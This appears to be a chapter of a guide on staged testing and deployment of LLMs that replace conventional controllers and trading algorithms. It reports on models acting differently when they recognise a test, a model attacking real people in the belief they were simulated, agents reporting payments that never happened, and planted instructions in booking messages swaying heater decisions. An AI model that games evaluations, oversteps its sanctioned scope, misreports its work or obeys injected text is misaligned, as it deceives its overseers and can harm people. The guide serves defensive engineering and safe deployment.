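A model may behave normally even when it suspects it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety evaluations at OpenAI and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the evaluations, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large one. True and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

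*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that seems to contradict this. Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the experimenter added a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. But the sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's. The experimenter calls the work tentative, and it used a single, rather artificial task.

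Nobody can yet correct test results for the effect of a model's awareness that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that Anthropic's investigators linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts. Anthropic published little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

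Models also make the opposite mistake of taking a real situation for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which a model attacked real people outside a cybersecurity test. In recreations of the incident, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. A test environment therefore also needs hard limits and should hold no credentials for live systems.

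A team can make its tests harder for the model to recognise by using real records and the live prompt format, and by leaving out labels such as "test account". It can also measure how much recognising a test changes the model's answers by replaying the same cases with and without telling the model that the replay tests safe behaviour. If the answers differ much, good test results are weak evidence about live use. Similar answers don't show that recognition has no effect, because the model may have recognised the test both times.

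Monitoring the replacement after testing also helps. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during use, and audits that search for bad behaviour, because each method misses some problems.

### Running beside the old component

In the second stage, the old component keeps control while the model receives the same live data and records what it would have done. The team can count late answers, invalid outputs and proposals that the safety filter would have changed. Because the inputs are real, they contain fewer signs of a test. But if the prompt lists the model's own past proposals next to temperatures that never respond to them, the model can infer that it isn't in control. The prompt should instead list the power that the heater actually used.

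Close agreement with the old component can be misleading. In the example room, x(next) = 0.9x + 0.1u, and the old controller set the heater's power at u = −4x. Suppose the LLM reacts five times as strongly, as if it used u = −20x. While the old controller keeps the room within 0.1 degrees of its target, its own outputs stay between −0.4 and 0.4, and the LLM's proposals stay between −2 and 2. The difference looks small for a heater with a range of −10 to 10.

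If the LLM took over, the room's temperature would become unstable, as it did earlier with K = 20. With one step every five minutes, the deviation would grow from 0.1 to 0.5 degrees in about an hour and a half. From then on, the heater would switch between its lowest and highest power at every step. The team could have predicted this by comparing how strongly each controller's proposals changed with the temperature, not only how far apart the proposals were.

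The later fleet's paper accounts resembled this stage. Its laboratory could learn a lot from them about how the agents made decisions, but not how the agents' orders would have affected prices.

### Limited live use

Next, the model takes control of a small part of the job, such as one room out of forty or one small trading account. The team should choose a part where it can tolerate the worst outcome. If the LLM overreacted while controlling one room, the team would notice within hours.

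Small differences are harder to judge, because results vary even when nothing has changed. Barton and colleagues found that identical prompt templates produced results about $3,500 apart. In one pair of setups that differed only by 15 minutes in timing, one lost $88 and the other gained $21. A building team can measure this variation by first running the old controller in two similar rooms for a few weeks. If the rooms' average errors differ by 0.3 degrees, a 0.2-degree difference between the LLM and the old controller means very little. Alternating the controllers by day, as the cooling-plant trial did, removes differences between rooms but not between days.

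The team also has to count the right events. In one of the laboratory's tests, 14.9% of the agents' tool calls failed even though the connection reported success. Counting only closed trades left out half of the positions' histories. This can distort a comparison if the new component holds positions longer.

European Union regulation RTS 6, adopted in 2017, requires a stage like this for investment firms that trade by algorithm. A firm must test an algorithm using a documented method before deploying or substantially updating it. The tests must check that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, follows the trading venue's rules, and keeps working in stressed markets. Firms must also keep the test environment separate from live trading and confirm that their systems work correctly with the venue's.

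RTS 6 then requires a controlled start, with limits set in advance on the number of instruments and venues, the size of positions, and the price, value and number of orders. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the deployment. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Every year it must review its systems, including a stress test at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. That test could expose delays in a hosted LLM, which may slow down when the market and the provider's other customers are busy at the same time.

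The regulation sets no maximum failure rate and was written with ordinary algorithms in mind. It doesn't say whether a provider's new model version counts as a substantial update. A firm would be unwise to assume it doesn't, because the new version can change every decision.

### Full use with a way back

When the model takes over the whole job, the team should keep as much of the system unchanged as it can. Barton and colleagues kept the model version, prompt template, sampling settings and hardware the same during DX Terminal Pro's 21 live days, which they could do because they ran an open-weight model on dedicated machines. A team that rents a model can often pin it, so that the pipeline requests one exact version instead of the newest. Providers eventually withdraw old versions, so the contract should give the team enough notice to repeat the earlier stages.

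An update needs at least a new replay and a period running alongside the old component before it goes live. The laboratory now repeats its replay comparison whenever a new model comes out. A changed prompt needs the same tests, as the moved sentence about fees showed.

Each log entry should contain the full prompt, the versions of the model and prompt, the settings, the raw answer, the result of every check and the action that followed. With these records, the laboratory could tell whether a missed trade came from a model error, contradictory instructions from the owner or a correct rejection. The log should not rely on the model's account of events, because some agents in the later fleet reported income from payments that the simulated exchange never made.

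Drift alarms catch changes that can't be seen in any single log entry. A team could rerun 200 saved cases every night and count how many answers differ from the originals. If 10% normally differ, the expected count is 20, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4. An alarm at 33, about three standard deviations higher, would rarely go off by chance. If 90% normally differ, the same margin puts the alarm at about 193, and many real changes won't raise the count that far. An unstable model is therefore harder to monitor, even if its decisions are just as good. For numerical outputs such as heater power, the team can compare averages instead. It should also track response times and temperature error.

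The team can go back to the old optimizer only if it still works. The simplest way to keep it working is to reverse the second stage, so that the old component runs beside the model and the team checks its outputs. If the old component is a PID controller, its integral term will keep adding up errors that the controller can't correct while the model is in charge, so it could output an extreme power setting when it takes over. Engineers prevent this by continually resetting the integral to match the power actually in use. The team should also run the system on the old controller for one day every month, because a handover that nobody has practised may fail when it is needed.

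### The acceptance record

An acceptance record lists each guarantee in the inventory and what happened to it. Suppose an office building's team wants an LLM to set a heater's power every five minutes, because the LLM can read staff notes and booking messages. The filter from the previous section checks each proposal, the PID controller is the fallback, and the shut-off is independent. The trial figures in this table are invented.

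| PID controller's guarantee | Status | Evidence | Who accepts the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power stays in the heater's range | Kept | The heater enforces it | No loss |
| If the temperature settles, it settles at the set point | Weaker: never more than 6 degrees too warm | Proof for the filter; average live error of 0.9 degrees, against 0.7 for the PID controller | Building manager |
| The deviation shrinks from any starting temperature | Lost | No runaway drift in 25,920 live decisions, which supports a rate of 1 in 8,600 at best | Building manager |
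| Same history of errors, same power | Lost | Proposals changed in 18% of 1,000 cases, each run three times | Control engineer |
| Immediate response | Weaker: an answer within 60 seconds, from the PID controller if necessary | A timer outside the model, which acted in 0.4% of cycles | Control engineer |
| No instructions in the inputs | Lost | Planted instructions changed the proposal in 14 of 200 booking messages | Nobody |
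| Objective is zero error | Weaker: the prompt states the objective | Average live error, as above | Building manager |

Whoever accepts a loss should be accountable for its effects, and preferably should not be the engineer who built the replacement. Each entry based on tests also needs a date, a model version and a prompt version, and it lapses when the model or prompt changes. The entries for the heater's range, the filter's proof and the timer remain valid because they don't depend on the model.

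This record does not support full use, because nobody has accepted the risk from booking messages. The manager may tolerate a slightly larger temperature error but not letting visitors influence the heater through those messages. The team could use ordinary code to pass only the time and number of guests from each booking to the LLM, then repeat the tests. If the LLM was using only those two values, a short rule could adjust the set point instead, and the team should keep the PID controller.
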